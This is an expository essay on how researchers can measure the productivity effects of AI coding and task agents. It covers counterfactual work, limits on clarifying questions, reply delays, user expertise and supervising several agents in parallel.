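A better time estimate wouldn't solve the problem of work that people do only because AI makes it easy. In a sample of eight pieces of work by one person, about three and a half would not have happened without AI, and they made up 47% of the estimated hours. Epoch AI raises the same problem in an analysis of engineers working on OpenAI's Codex.

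The transcripts also cover only the tasks people chose to give an agent. In METR's example, a researcher codes with Claude Code for four hours, four times as fast as without it, and spends another four hours in meetings. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of 8, so the speedup over the whole day is 2.5-fold. More transcripts would make the estimates for individuals steadier, but they wouldn't show what those people would have done without the AI. Finding that out requires a comparison in which some people or tasks go without it.

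### Changing one condition at a time

Researchers can identify a bottleneck more directly by changing one part of the interaction and keeping the rest the same. They have most often varied the number of questions an agent may ask.

Zhang and colleagues gave eight models 382 customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%, and the agents still scored 86% to 94% of what they had scored without a limit. Many of the questions therefore added little to the score, but some mattered. In the 10-hour example, halving the time spent answering would save the user 15 minutes, but that saving would disappear if the missing answers led to 15 more minutes of repairs.

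Raising the limit on questions doesn't always help. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), success on shop and airline tasks rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell. In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), where agents question a simulated developer before describing a program, one combination of models did worse when it could ask up to ten questions. This may be because agents ask the good questions first. *Asking What Matters* found that as agents asked more questions, users could answer a smaller share of them.

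The limit can also change which model looks best. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) allowed agents one, two or three questions before a web search, and the models' ranking changed with the number allowed. A model that picks the best question immediately has an advantage when it can ask only one, but following up well matters more when the limit is higher. Researchers should test several limits before ranking models.

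Zhang and colleagues' cost formula has no term for the delay before a person replies, so studying that delay needs a separate experiment. A simulated user could give every agent the same answers immediately, after ten minutes or after an hour. An agent that stops and waits would finish later without using more of the person's active time. An agent that carries on with a guess would finish sooner but might leave more to fix. An agent that works on another part of the task while waiting could avoid both problems.

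Expertise is harder to vary, because researchers can't assign people years of experience. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead compares users by their existing expertise, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude rated how well each user understood the task and whether the session succeeded. After adjustment for the type and value of the work, among other factors, novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, while everyone else did so 5% to 7% of the time.

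These differences fit the idea that people who understand the problem explain it better and notice mistakes sooner. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a user may look more expert in a session that goes well. An experiment could give everyone the same tasks and teach a randomly chosen half about the subject beforehand. If the lesson mainly reduced the time people spent checking the agent's work, for example, a clearer report from the agent might also reduce it.

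The number of agents one person supervises matters most when the person spends a lot of time waiting. In the 10-hour example, a person with one agent finishes two tasks in an eight-hour day. Since each task needs three hours of the person's attention, a second agent could raise this to at most 8/3, or about 2.7 tasks, and a third would add nothing. A person can keep about (H + W)/H agents busy, which is 1.3 here. If a task needed one hour of attention and five of waiting, the person could keep six busy. Switching between tasks takes time, so the real numbers would be lower.

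Eight of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran three coding sessions at once, often to use time they would otherwise have spent waiting. The researchers then built a tool that helps people plan parallel work and see which agent needs attention, and 16 developers did matched sets of short tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest moment. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect the agents.

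The experiment shows that keeping track of agents was a bottleneck, at least on short tasks. It can't show how many agents are too many, because it changed the tool and let the developers decide how many to run. METR's transcripts can't show this either. The person with the largest estimated time saving averaged more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52, but that person may have chosen tasks that were easier to run side by side. Researchers could test whether the number of agents explains the saving by assigning each participant one, two or four agents in random order, with similar tasks. They would need to count only work that passes review, because a person with four agents could also finish more by checking less.
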